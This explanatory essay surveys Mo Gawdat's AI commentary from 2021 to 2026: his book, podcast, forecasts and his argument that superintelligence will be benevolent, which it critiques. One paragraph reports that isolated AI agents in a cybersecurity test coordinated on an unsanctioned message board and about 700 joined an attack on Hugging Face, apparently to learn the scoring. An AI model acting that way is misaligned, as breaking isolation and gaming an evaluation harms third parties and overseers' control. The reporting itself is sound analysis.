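# Mo Gawdat on AI: his Slo Mo podcast, interviews and talks, 2021 to 2026

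## Who Mo Gawdat is and where he talks about AI

Mo Gawdat, born in Egypt in 1967, is an author, podcaster and former technology executive. He was chief business officer of Google X, the part of Google that works on speculative projects such as self-driving cars. Since 2021, much of his public life has been spent talking about artificial intelligence. He expects people to do a lot of harm with AI in the near term, but he expects AI far more intelligent than humans to bring a good future afterwards. He has made both claims in a book, occasionally on his own podcast, *Slo Mo*, and much more often on other people's podcasts and at live events. He is also the central figure of the 2026 documentary *Chasing Utopia*.

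### Career

Gawdat studied civil engineering at Ain Shams University in Cairo and later took an MBA in Maastricht. He started as a systems engineer at IBM Egypt, moved into sales there, then worked for the technology company NCR in Abu Dhabi before spending seven and a half years at Microsoft. He joined Google in 2007 to start its business in emerging markets, moved to Google X in 2013 and left in 2018, according to Black Country Radio's *EMERGENCY EPISODE*, a page for one of his 2023 interviews.

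After his first years at IBM, Gawdat's jobs were in business, and none was in AI research. In a September 2021 interview for *The Times*, he told Hugo Rifkind about a project to bring Google to its "next four billion" users. In a country like Bangladesh, that meant getting the internet economy going before Google had much to sell. Podcast hosts tend to obscure this background. Geoff Nielson opens Digital Disruption's *Ex-Google Officer on AI, Capitalism, and the Future of Humanity* by calling him the former head of Google X, a post he did not hold, and Young and Profiting's *Mo Gawdat* describes him as an AI expert.

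In the introduction to *Scary Smart* (2021; German edition 2022), his book on AI, Gawdat predicts that experts will criticise it, because becoming an expert in AI requires a narrow view that leaves out ethics, emotion and compassion. In the same pages he calls his insight into the core of AI development unique. His point about experts is partly fair, since much of the book is about how ordinary people behave. But he is also discounting criticism in advance, and specialists do study some of the subjects he makes claims about, such as when machines will overtake humans and how they acquire their values.

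Gawdat's other main public subject is happiness, and many of his listeners know him for that and not for AI. After his son Ali died in 2014 when a routine appendix operation went wrong, Gawdat wrote *Solve for Happy* (2017) in tribute to him and founded a campaign called One Billion Happy.

### The robot arms

Gawdat traces his worry about AI to a group of robot arms at Google X. As he told Rifkind, engineers had set the arms to learn how to pick up children's toys as gently as a hand would. For weeks the arms failed, and he walked past them every day without paying much attention. Then one arm picked up a yellow ball and held it up to the camera. The next day all the arms could do it, and two days later they could pick up anything.

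The introduction to *Scary Smart* uses cars to explain how all the arms could learn from one arm's success. When a human driver has an accident, that driver learns from it, but when a self-driving car makes a mistake, every self-driving car learns from it, including cars not yet built.

He had seen machines learn quickly before, and had loved it. One Google system, left to watch YouTube, began searching for cat videos on its own. Later Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, an AI company Google had bought, gave a confidential briefing on a program that was learning Atari games. By Gawdat's account, it played well after four hours, found new strategies after five and was the best player in the world after six. But the arms made him think of children. "It hit me that they are children," he told Rifkind, "but very, very fast children", and children watch the adults around them.

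This story is weak evidence about where AI is heading. Gawdat, an executive with a book to promote, was recalling it years later, and gripping toys is much simpler than outthinking people. But it does explain why he compares AI to children whenever he has to explain it.

### *Scary Smart* and the inevitables

Readers need a few terms to follow the book's argument. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend or value. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. For example, an agent asked to arrange a holiday would search, compare options and book, while a simple chatbot would only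 make suggestions.

The book opens in 2055, with the reader and an old, frail Gawdat sitting by a campfire in the middle of nowhere. Either they are hiding from the machines, or the machines have freed them from work to enjoy nature. He promises to reveal which at the end, but explains in the introduction that he doesn't yet know, because the outcome depends on what ordinary people do over the next ten years. The publisher, Pan Macmillan, also presents it as a book for general readers, not for engineers or policy makers.

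Gawdat bases his argument on two forecasts. He writes that by 2029 machine intelligence will have moved from specific tasks to general intelligence and will be smarter than humans. By 2049, he predicts, it will be a billion times smarter than the smartest person, a gap he compares to the one between Einstein and a housefly. He argues that proposed controls such as firewalls, laws, sealed boxes and limits on electricity will fail because the cleverest hacker always finds a way past them, and that hacker will soon be a machine.

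Gawdat therefore argues that what AI does will depend on its values. He gives the example of an AI told to solve global warming. It might cut back our wasteful way of life or get rid of us, and intelligence alone does not determine which. He thinks machines take their values from the information people feed them as well as from their code, citing three cases. Alice, an assistant from the Russian company Yandex, was endorsing Stalin's terror within two weeks of its launch. Microsoft shut down its Twitter bot Tay after 16 hours, by which time it was praising Hitler. Researchers at MIT built Norman, a "psychopath" AI, by training it on material from the darker side of Reddit. Gawdat concludes that people should raise AI as good parents raise a child, by example. He compares it to Superman, who turned out well because the Kents adopted him but might have become a supervillain if a greedy, aggressive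 couple had raised him.

The three cases show that bad input gives bad output, but they are weaker evidence for the remedy. The MIT team made Norman bad on purpose to show this effect, and Microsoft blamed Tay's behavior on trolls who had set out to corrupt it. Neither case is much evidence of whether the everyday decency of millions of people would shape a machine in the same way.

In the first half of the book, Gawdat also sets out what he calls the inevitables, developments that he says nobody can prevent. The third chapter is titled "The three inevitables", but summaries differ on what the three are. Walker & Dunlop, a property finance company that interviewed him on its webcast, lists them as AI being here to stay, AI outsmarting humans, and bad things happening because of it. BookLab's *Scary Smart* has almost the same list, but adds that the bad things will happen "at least in the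 short term". The review from the IET, the British engineers' institution, lists them as AI is coming, you can't stop it, and it will be smarter than humans. That version splits the first point in two and omits the one about harm. The Walker & Dunlop and BookLab version fits the book better, since the fourth chapter is about a mild dystopia and the first half comes under the heading of the scary part.

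Gawdat told Digital Disruption that he now calls the first inevitable the first dilemma, meaning a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side protects its own interest and everyone ends up worse off. Whoever holds wealth or power expects to lose it if a competitor leads in AI, so nobody stops. The second dilemma comes when AI is put to use. A law firm that adopts AI forces its rivals to adopt it too, and generals face the same pressure, until people hand decisions over to AI completely. The first dilemma gives a reason for one of the three inevitables (AI will happen), and the second is a further prediction about where the race leads.

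Gawdat seems to mean "inevitable" less strongly than the word suggests. When Nielson pressed him, Gawdat said it was "just my conviction" and that anyone who claims to know the future is too arrogant, though he added that he found it difficult to imagine other outcomes.

### *Slo Mo*

Gawdat released the first episode of his podcast *Slo Mo* on 19 April 2020, more than a year before *Scary Smart*. Apple's catalogue lists 319 episodes and describes the show as conversations with "some of his wisest friends" about purpose, happiness and fulfilment. The description does not mention AI.

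Across two periods in 2022 and 2024, only two of 56 episodes of Gawdat's *Slo Mo* were mainly about AI. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Slo Mo* lists 26 episodes between April and September 2022, including one on AI with the engineer Christopher Nguyen on 16 April. Another 30 came out between late March and 12 October 2024, including one on AI with the AI ethicist Rumman Chowdhury on 28 June. The futurist Kevin Kelly came on three weeks later to talk about optimism and the future more generally. The other guests included a gut-health specialist, a fire officer and a Dutch prince. These counts may understate AI's share of the whole run, because they leave out the years when Gawdat had most reason to book AI guests: 2021, when the book came out, and 2023, when interest in AI surged after the release of ChatGPT.

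The show stopped in October 2024, after turning to politics and economics with a miniseries called "It's Not What They Told You". The last episode was an interview with the economist Jeffrey Sachs about American power and nuclear war. The German list on Neuer Weg's *Mo Gawdat (Medienpräsenz)* gives its first chapter as "goodbye... for now". The Sachs interview is the newest episode on Anghami's *Slo Mo* page, and Apple's catalogue gives the show's active years as 2020 to 2024, so neither indicates that he has resumed it. Since then, his views on AI can be found mostly in his guest appearances.

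### Appearances elsewhere

There is plenty to look at. By March 2026 Ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of Mo Gawdat* counted 674 episodes across 355 podcasts, though the total includes shows that only mention him, and many of the rest are about grief or love. These are the main occasions on which he has talked about AI:

- **September and October 2021:** interviews for the launch of *Scary Smart*. The law firm behind DLA Piper's *Part 1* (2021) had him on its podcast on 22 September and announced him as a keynote speaker at its technology summit on 5 October. The Indigo Podcast followed on 28 September, with 71 minutes on the book in Metacast's *Mo Gawdat on Scary Smart* (2021), then Rifkind in *The Times* on 29 September.
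- **25 January 2022:** an episode of Talks at Google (2022), the speaker series of his former employer.
- **12 October 2022:** a keynote to privacy professionals in Austin, Texas, which is online as IAPP's *Former Google chief business officer Mo Gawdat explores humanity's relationship with technology* (2022).
- **2023:** the round of podcasts after ChatGPT, including Young and Profiting, Tom Bilyeu's Impact Theory and, in June, The Diary of a CEO.
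- **2025:** Impact Theory again. Bilyeu put him in the show's "best of" compilation on 23 December.
- **2026:** a conference talk in Barcelona in September, and an appearance in Baku.

Βλαχάκης (2026), in *Mo Gawdat*, reported for the Greek site Techblog that Gawdat recalled in Barcelona that no media outlet had wanted to hear about AI in 2021 or 2022, and that ChatGPT changed everything. His account doesn't quite match the dates above. ChatGPT changed the size of the audience, but a national newspaper had already interviewed him at length in the week the book came out, and so had a string of podcasts.

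### Commercial interests

Gawdat has several sources of income relevant to what he says about AI. He gives paid talks and sells books, including *Alive*, which he wrote in dialogue with an AI persona named Trixie. Digital Disruption lists him as chief AI officer of Flight Story, the media company of Steven Bartlett, who hosts The Diary of a CEO. Gawdat called Bartlett a dear friend when introducing him on *Slo Mo* in 2022.

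He also starts companies, more than 20 according to his publicity. Howes, in *How To Prepare For The Inevitable Future With Artificial Intelligence*, mentions T0day, a 2019 venture to reinvent consumerism. His current company is Emma.love, which uses AI to match people for relationships, friendship and business. Βλαχάκης reports that Gawdat told the Barcelona audience it would launch on 1 October 2026 and was, by his own figure, already worth $100 million. In the same talk he argued that discussion of AGI mainly supports the valuations of companies such as OpenAI, which have to raise enormous sums.

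Gawdat's financial interests matter most when he uses his own company as evidence. They don't make him wrong about AI, and they could favor either alarm, which can sell a book, or hope, which can sell an app. He said in Barcelona that building Emma in 2022 would have taken about 400 engineers and four years, and that a very small team is now building it, with AI as marketing chief and chief of staff. That may well be true, but it is also a founder's pitch. He mixes commentary with promotion on podcasts too. The notes to his February 2026 interview on The Brave Table advertise a discussion of "raising ethical AI through human action" and link to the waiting list for Emma.

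## What he warns of: people misusing AI

Gawdat warns that people can do harm with AI even if it never turns against anyone. On Digital Disruption he called intelligence "a force without polarity", which people can use to find cures or build better weapons. What AI does in the next few years therefore depends on who owns it and what they want, and he thinks most of the owners want to stay ahead of somebody else. He says most AI investment goes into "killing, spying, gambling and selling", where "killing" means what the people doing it call defence.

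This warning is hard to dismiss because an employer who wants to cut staff, or a campaign that wants to fake a speech, can do it with tools already on sale. It doesn't depend on superintelligence or on machines having bad intentions.

On Young and Profiting in 2023 he went further and said he avoids talking about existential risk at all. He said it distracts from the immediate threats and is too improbable to be worth discussing now, since "we may not make it that far". The risk of distraction may be a good reason to focus on immediate threats, but it doesn't show that existential risk is improbable. Earlier in the same interview, he had acknowledged some probability of such a catastrophe within 10 to 20 years.

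He also said that developers had broken three rules that everyone he knew in the field accepted: keep AI off the open internet, don't teach it to write code, and don't let AIs instruct other AIs. Without these rules, one AI can prompt another to write code that acts on the whole web, with no person involved. He admitted that nothing had gone wrong yet.

OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though no greedy or hostile person had told them to. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the scoring worked. Gawdat could fairly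 reply that a company in a hurry had failed to contain them, but then "misuse" has to cover carelessness as well as greed and malice.

### Why nobody stops

In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause for six months so that safety work could catch up. In Gawdat's paraphrase, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, answered that he couldn't stop unless someone could guarantee that Meta, Amazon and the others would stop too. He added that even then, two kids in a garage in Singapore might carry on, and that he had shareholders to answer to.

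Gawdat's first inevitable rests on a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each choose whether to pause or race, and rate the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If both pause, both are safer and get 3. If only one races, it wins the market and gets 4, while the other gets 1. If both race, neither gains an edge and both live with the extra danger, so each gets 2.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
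| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A doesn't know what B will do. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both pausing.

Greed plays no part in that reasoning. Gawdat calls Pichai an amazing human being, and Pichai still takes part in the race. But elsewhere Gawdat blames the greed and poor morals of the people in charge. Better leaders would help if greed is the problem, but if the dilemma is the problem, they would face the same incentives and could escape only through an agreement they could trust.

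The trap also depends on winning alone being worth more than pausing together. If it were worth less, A would be glad to pause for as long as it trusted B. Gawdat's own way out fits this. On Digital Disruption he said that nations have only ever cooperated on such things for one of two reasons. One is mutually assured destruction, as with nuclear weapons. The other, which he would much prefer, is what he calls mutually assured prosperity. His example is CERN, the particle physics laboratory, which no country could have built alone. Fear of destruction lowers the value of winning alone (the 4), and shared prosperity raises the value of pausing together (the 3).

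Trust remains a problem, which he concedes is harder to solve for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Countries can detect a nuclear test anywhere in the world, he told Young and Profiting, but they have nothing like that for AI.

Without good information, a race can continue after its original cause is gone. Gawdat says that Trixie, his AI co-author, told him that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the American atomic bomb, was driven by fear of a German one, and that the Germans had already stopped. A chatbot is a poor source for this, and German nuclear research continued until 1945. But by 1942, just as the Manhattan Project was starting, the German army had given up on getting a bomb in time for the war.

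### The forecasts of 2023

Gawdat told Young and Profiting that he had a top three of immediate threats, and then listed four.

He began with concentrated power. A landlord needed a lot of land to become much richer than the peasants, a factory owner needed only a couple of factories, and the owner of an app like Instagram needs only the app. With AI, he said, everyone will happily type prompts while a very few companies own the "digital soil". He expects a gap in intelligence as well as money. The first person to connect a brain directly to an AI would have every reason to keep that advantage.

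He next warned about jobs, saying that AI could already do the work of graphic designers, developers, lawyers and bank researchers much better than they could, and that governments should prepare something like a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. He acknowledged the usual objection that spreadsheets were supposed to eliminate accountants and didn't. He answered that employers once hired people for their strength and later for their knowledge, and that he didn't know what other skill would be left once machines supplied intelligence too. But a few minutes later he named one, human connection, and called it the top skill of the future. That weakens his case that no new work will appear, although it doesn't establish how many people could earn a living that way.

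The third threat was the end of truth, when people can no longer tell what is real. He wanted governments to make it a crime to publish AI-generated content without a label, and he expected the US elections to be "patient zero". The last threat he named was AI in the wrong hands, though he admitted that Americans, Russians and Chinese would disagree about whose hands those are.

*AI Expert's Urgent Wake-Up Call* (2023), a set of notes on Gawdat's June 2023 appearance on Peter Diamandis's podcast Moonshots, reports that he expected disruption to jobs, truth and democracy, and more concentrated power, within two to three years. He was less precise on Young and Profiting, where he said the threats would become quite significant over the next year or two, people would lose their jobs to someone who uses AI better over five to ten years, and the troubles might last until 2037. The Moonshots forecast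 fell due between mid-2025 and mid-2026, but much of the Young and Profiting forecast is not yet due.

### Seven areas

By April 2025, when he returned to Tom Bilyeu's Impact Theory, the list had grown to seven, with the acronym FACE RIPs. Impact Theory's *AI Is Creating a New God* describes a short-term dystopia "due to human greed", and Summify's *FINAL WARNING*, a digest of what appears to be the same conversation, spells out most of the letters. The full list is freedom, accountability, connection, economics, reality, innovation and power. In an interview for the show Silicon Valley Girl, transcribed in Sozai's *Ex-Google Exec*, he said that six of them come in pairs and that the other, accountability, is the cause of the rest.

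Gawdat expects AI to take over invention and then every task it does better than people, with unemployment of 10, 20 or 30% in certain sectors within a few years. He thinks capitalism profits from the gap between what labour costs and what it produces, so once owners no longer need the labour, keeping people content becomes a chore for them. Governments would start paying a basic income out of taxes on the owners of AI platforms, but in time the owners would be powerful enough to refuse to pay those taxes.

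He also points out that consumers account for roughly two thirds of the American economy, so if people have no wages, nobody buys what the machines make. This is hard to reconcile with the last point, because owners who need customers have a reason to pay the tax. The prisoner's dilemma can reconcile the two, though he doesn't use it here. Each company keeps all the savings from cutting its own staff, while the lost spending is spread over every company, so they may all cut staff even though they all end up worse off.

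Gawdat pairs power with freedom. The best hunter could feed a tribe for another week and the best farmer for another season, he says, and their rewards grew with the number of people they could reach. People who control AI would reach everyone. He also pairs reality with connection. He once exchanged texts, photos, voice messages and videos with a woman from a dating app for six weeks before they met, and felt very close to her. AI could now generate all of it. He links this to freedom too, arguing that people don't start an uprising with a chatbot.

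Gawdat's concern about accountability is that someone can change other people's lives without asking them or answering for it. He uses the name of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for a type of person, the disruptor who sees a future and sets out to make it. "Nobody asked me if I want that to be my future," he said.

He gave the seven areas again on The Diary of a CEO that August, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). Apart from the unemployment figures, most of them are too vague to check as forecasts. A "redefinition" of freedom or reality could describe almost any change, and social media had arguably already caused one.

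### Barcelona, September 2026

In his Barcelona keynote, according to Βλαχάκης, Gawdat said the world will be unrecognisable by the end of 2027. But he also admitted that the headlines don't yet match most people's experience. The news is full of AGI, he said, while ChatGPT still flatters its users in every answer and businesses rarely put agents to real use. Jobs aren't vanishing as the headlines claim, either. He said AI has so far mainly replaced call-centre workers, and a fair number of the companies that replaced them lost money and customers and brought people back.

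He attributes this to insiders being about a year ahead. They already see the results in mathematics, science and code, while everyone else is waiting for better interfaces, as most people waited for Windows and the Mac before using a computer. He expects an "agentic explosion" within months, or a year at most. He stressed teams of 20 or 1,000 agents working on one problem for days or weeks, which he equates with decades of human research. He said the most critical problem people are giving these agents is AI that examines and improves itself, faster and faster.

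Gawdat doesn't define "unrecognisable", so his prediction about 2027 can hardly be proved wrong. His claims about agents are more specific, and the Hugging Face incident had already shown that large numbers of agents can work together, although they did so in a way nobody wanted.

### Jobs

*Tech Whistleblower* (2026), The Diary Of CEO's description of an episode from 1 June, says Gawdat predicts that 30% of jobs will disappear by 2027. Less than four months later, he told the Barcelona audience that the losses were mostly in call centres. The show may have made his prediction sound stronger, since on Silicon Valley Girl he gave 30% as the top of a range for certain sectors. But he has also been blunt himself, and Burleigh (2025) reported in *Fortune* that he called the idea of AI creating new jobs "100% crap".

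The figures for 2026 are closer to what Gawdat said in Barcelona than to what he said in June. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France (*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, October 2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Head Topics (*StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026) reported that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause.

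The 2023 forecast was wrong if it meant mass job losses by mid-2026, but partly right if it meant disruption that starts with the young, at least in the United States and probably in France. Gawdat described that mechanism quite well on Silicon Valley Girl. He said AI does the junior work first, so companies stop hiring graduates (he put the drop at 23%), and later a middle manager who loses a job has to compete like a new graduate. The evidence so far covers the first step.

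### Power and truth

His prediction about power is harder to judge because he never said how he would measure it. A few companies reach far more people than they did. ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million in October 2025, according to *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (Tech.eu, October 2025). But the "digital soil" has been easier to share than he expected. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) covered a congressional report that found American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, adopting Chinese models that anyone can download. Gawdat advised the Barcelona audience to mix Western tools with Chinese ones, many of them open source. He seems to have been right that the largest companies would gain influence, but too pessimistic about how few would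 own the technology.

He seems to have been right about AI's danger to truth, but wrong to expect it in the 2024 election. Nieman Lab reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (November 2026) that, by one count, this spending in the 2026 midterms was over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. That puts the 2024 figure at little more than $60,000. The count leaves out fakes that people shared for free, so it may understate the problem in both years.

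By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% did not disclose it, according to Fortune (October 2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...*. This is good evidence for his complaint about labels, but much weaker evidence for an end of truth. Some of the ads were deepfakes, including a monologue that a Texas Senate candidate never gave, but others just used AI in place of stock footage. The count also doesn't measure how many voters were fooled.

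### Does AI double in power every six months?

According to Summify, Gawdat says that AI doubles in power every 5.7 to 5.9 months. Such precise figures suggest a measurement, but AI "power" has no unit.

METR's measurements give a similar number. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that AI could handle coding tasks that take people about an hour, and that this length had been doubling every six months. An AI that moves from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks has clearly improved, but it hasn't become twice as intelligent or twice as useful to an employer.

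That pace is now too slow. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. If the doubling time was six months then, it would be about three now. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research, which is a partial version of the self-improvement Gawdat described in Barcelona.

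"Well-specified" matters because most jobs include vague instructions and other people. Gawdat told Silicon Valley Girl that AI can't yet do a head of operations' job because it has to deal with "the stupid interfaces of humans". That would help explain how the measurements can improve quickly while employment barely changes.

His own estimates of AI's intelligence have been worse. In 2023 he took ChatGPT's IQ to be 155, assumed that each new version would be ten times smarter, and said on Young and Profiting to expect an IQ of 1,500 within two years. IQ ranks people against each other, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a score of 1,500 would be 93 standard deviations above the average, which has no meaning. In 2025, on Digital Disruption, he put the figure at perhaps 300, adding "It's not measured, but that's my estimation".

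### Were weapons the largest use of AI?

Βλαχάκης also reports Gawdat claiming in Barcelona that autonomous weapons were the most massive use of AI in 2025. This is false by number of users, since 800 million people use ChatGPT every week. He may have meant spending, but Βλαχάκης gives no figure from him, and governments keep much of their military spending secret. On Digital Disruption, Gawdat had made the broader claim that killing, spying, gambling and selling together take most of the investment. That is easier to defend because "selling" can include all online advertising, but it could be true even if weapons weren't the largest part.

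He may have meant that weapons should worry people more than any other use of AI. He told Digital Disruption that AI-enabled autonomous killing had already happened in the Middle East in 2024, and that people missed it because the machines didn't look like the robots in films. People can share his worry about these weapons without agreeing that they are the most worrying use of AI.

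## Why he expects a good outcome, and how that hope changed

Gawdat's warnings about misuse mostly concern the next 12 to 15 years. He expects a very good future after that, for three main reasons. People can teach AI good values by example, which he calls raising AI. AI will become too intelligent to be cruel. And competition will force people to hand their decisions over to AI, which will make better ones. He stressed the first reason most around 2021, the second around 2023 and the third around 2025. He had given all three by April 2022, although the changing emphasis can make it look as if he began with a warning and gradually talked himself into hope.

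### The hope from 2021 to 2025

When *Scary Smart* was published, Gawdat's main hope was that people would raise AI well. In September 2021 he told Rifkind that the way people were teaching machines would make them "absolute supervillains". He conceded that changing everybody's behaviour would be no easier than changing the companies', but said "it is the only way".

In *Mo Gawdat on the unstoppable growth of artificial intelligence*, a piece for his publisher's site about the same book, Gawdat wrote that AI would find the righteous answer to many ethical questions by itself, and that the answer would favour abundance and life. He said people only needed to speed this up, or at least stop getting in the way. If so, the outcome doesn't depend entirely on AI's upbringing, because a good example only affects how soon AI becomes good.

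In April 2022, Gawdat was already telling Walker & Dunlop that he was "very optimistic" about the day people hand over completely to smarter machines. He imagined the machines on two sides of a war asking whether they really had to kill a million people, and settling the conflict between themselves in a microsecond. He told almost the same story in 2025.

On Young and Profiting in 2023, he called AI's eventual goodwill the "fourth inevitable" (the transcript has "the force inevitable", almost certainly a mishearing) and said he had left it out of *Scary Smart* because he didn't think the world was ready. That seems to conflict with the 2022 interview, where he said he discussed it at the end of the book. He also described AI as growing from an infant into an angry teenager and then an adult. In 2022 he said the danger of the teenage years was that machines would resent people's attempts to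 control them. By 2023 he saw the danger as mainly that bad people could still control the machines.

In 2025 Gawdat's hope rested mainly on the handover, which he now called the second dilemma. He told Digital Disruption that the handover was 12 to 15 years away, and a few minutes later that it would take five to seven years, or 12 at most. He now expected less from good examples, "hoping that we shorten the dystopia". He said models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote, so they will outgrow their parents whatever the parents do.

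The change he himself acknowledges was towards pessimism. In August 2025 he said on The Diary of a CEO, in the interview transcribed by The Singju Post, that he no longer thought people could avoid a short-term dystopia. He was hopeful from the start, but in 2021 he thought people's behaviour would decide whether AI turned out well, and by 2025 he thought it would decide only how long they suffered before it did.

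He still gives the older reasons. Moonstone's *Why AI could change everything we value about work and wealth* reports that he used all of them in a keynote at the annual conference of PSG, a South African financial services company. By then "the fourth inevitable" meant the handover, but he still ended with the Superman analogy and the need to teach ethics to AI.

### Abundance and the Baku press conference

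At the INMerge Summit in Baku on 30 November and 1 December 2026, Gawdat talked about abundance, his word for an economy in which AI makes goods and services so cheap that scarcity stops driving competition. The Astana Times reported that he told a press conference the main obstacle is institutions and culture, because the people who run existing systems may have little reason to change them (*Mo Gawdat Calls for Rethinking Education in Age of AI*, 2026).

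He has used the same picture of abundance for years. On Young and Profiting, and in an interview with the website Thought Economics, he described picking an apple from one tree and an iPhone from another. Both are arrangements of particles, he reasons, so with enough intelligence a phone needn't cost more than an apple. At most this shows that cheap phones are physically possible. The owners of the technology could still keep the gains, and Gawdat himself expects the owners of AI to keep most of them at first. APA's *AI replacing human labor requires changes to existing economic model* (2026) reports that he repeated his warning about lost purchasing power on a panel at the same summit.

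AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is better evidence for him because it made protein structures, which had been scarce, very cheap to obtain. It raised the number of available structures from about 200,000 to more than 200 million. He overstates the achievement when he says it solved protein folding entirely, because AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape and not how the protein folds into it.

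He made a more concrete proposal for schools, which was to give students a "105 IQ task" without AI, then a "250 IQ task" with any tools they like, and then a problem that nobody has ever solved. IQ isn't a measure of task difficulty, but the order makes sense, because students who have never worked unaided will struggle to tell when the AI is wrong. Gawdat told Digital Disruption that his own engineering school banned scientific calculators for the first three years.

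A helpful AI could produce abundance, and better schooling would help people use it, but neither idea gives a reason to expect AI to be kind. The hope that AI will want to help still depends on the older arguments.

### The argument from intelligence to benevolence

Put together from his talks, the main argument goes like this:

1. People do so much harm because they are clever enough to gain power, but not clever enough to avoid waste and conflict.
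2. The more intelligent something is, the less it wastes.
3. War and killing are wasteful.
4. AI will become far more intelligent than people.
5. Competition will force people to hand their decisions over to AI.
6. Therefore, once they have done so, AI will end most of the harm and treat people well.

Gawdat supports the first premise with a curve relating intelligence to the good people do. On Digital Disruption he said that people do more good as they get more intelligent, up to the point where they can become politicians or corporate leaders but still can't talk to their enemies. At that point the effect turns negative, but it recovers with still more intelligence. Moonstone calls this dip the "stupidity value", though Gawdat may well have said "valley". The curve is a problem for his argument because it includes a stretch where more intelligence makes things worse. Nobody has data on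 the part where he expects it to recover.

At the PSG conference he also mentioned Google co-founder Larry Page's "toothbrush test", the idea that the best businesses solve real problems for billions of people. But Google made most of its money from advertising, and "selling" is on Gawdat's own list of bad uses for AI.

He supports the second premise with physics. Under the second law of thermodynamics, disorder, or entropy, tends to increase. Gawdat says that intelligence exists to bring order back, and that the greatest intelligence does so with the least waste, which he calls the "minimum energy principle". But the second law doesn't give intelligence a purpose. A fridge creates order inside by pushing more disorder into the kitchen as heat, and a data centre does much the same. Physicists do have a minimum energy principle, but it describes the state in which a physical system settles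 and doesn't apply to an agent's goals. Order also isn't the same as goodness, since a prison can be very orderly.

### The orthogonality thesis

The main objection comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at working out how to reach any goal.

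His best-known example is an AI whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It would avoid waste as much as Gawdat's machines do, but it would count the steel in a bridge as wasted. So the second premise can be true and the conclusion still false, because what counts as waste depends on the AI's goal. Abundance doesn't solve this, since an AI with no limit on how many paper clips it tries to make would never have enough steel.

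Bostrom's thesis is only that a brilliant machine with a terrible goal is possible, not that anyone is likely to build one. But Gawdat says a good outcome is inevitable, and a real possibility of a bad one is enough to refute that.

Gawdat has more or less accepted the thesis. He told Walker & Dunlop that a girl raised in the Middle East will learn to dress conservatively, while one raised near Copacabana Beach will learn to wear a G-string, and that neither is smarter. He said people act on "ethics and values, as informed by our intelligence". He makes the same point with his global-warming example. In the version he gave Thought Economics, the AI that spares people does so because it loves "Mummy and Daddy", not because it is cleverer.

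He could answer that he means more by "intelligence" than Bostrom does. On Young and Profiting he said that morality is part of enlightenment, "the ultimate form of intelligence", and on Digital Disruption that superior intelligence is altruistic by definition. But this broader meaning makes the fourth premise harder to support, because AI companies are building systems that write code and prove theorems, and nobody has shown that this leads to enlightenment.

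He also says that the most intelligent being on Earth is life itself. People protect a village by killing the tigers, he argues, while life makes more gazelles, more tigers and more trees. But an ecosystem can thrive while individuals in it are harmed. "Occasionally there will be an attack on a child in a village," he told Young and Profiting, and the ecosystem will go on growing. Most species that ever lived are extinct, so an AI that cared for people as nature does would not be very reassuring.

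### Is conflict unintelligent?

Gawdat's best reply is that fighting is a stupid way to get almost anything. He has a point, and political scientists have made it more carefully. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon pointed out that war destroys things both sides value, so there should usually be a deal they both prefer to fighting. The two sides may fail to reach it because each hides its real strength, or because neither trusts the other to keep its word.

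Suppose two countries both want land worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 20 in the fighting, whoever won. Each can then expect 30 from a war (half of 100, minus 20), so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than 30. AIs that could inspect each other's forces and calculate quickly might find such a split when generals couldn't. This is roughly Gawdat's story about the microsecond, and it has some merit.

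But suppose a superintelligence has a 95% chance of winning and would lose only 1 from the fighting itself. It can expect 94 from fighting, so it will accept a deal only if it gets at least that much. People would get at most 6, which would leave them with peace but hardly any land. Avoiding waste can prevent a war without producing a fair settlement, and the weaker people become, the worse the settlement gets for them.

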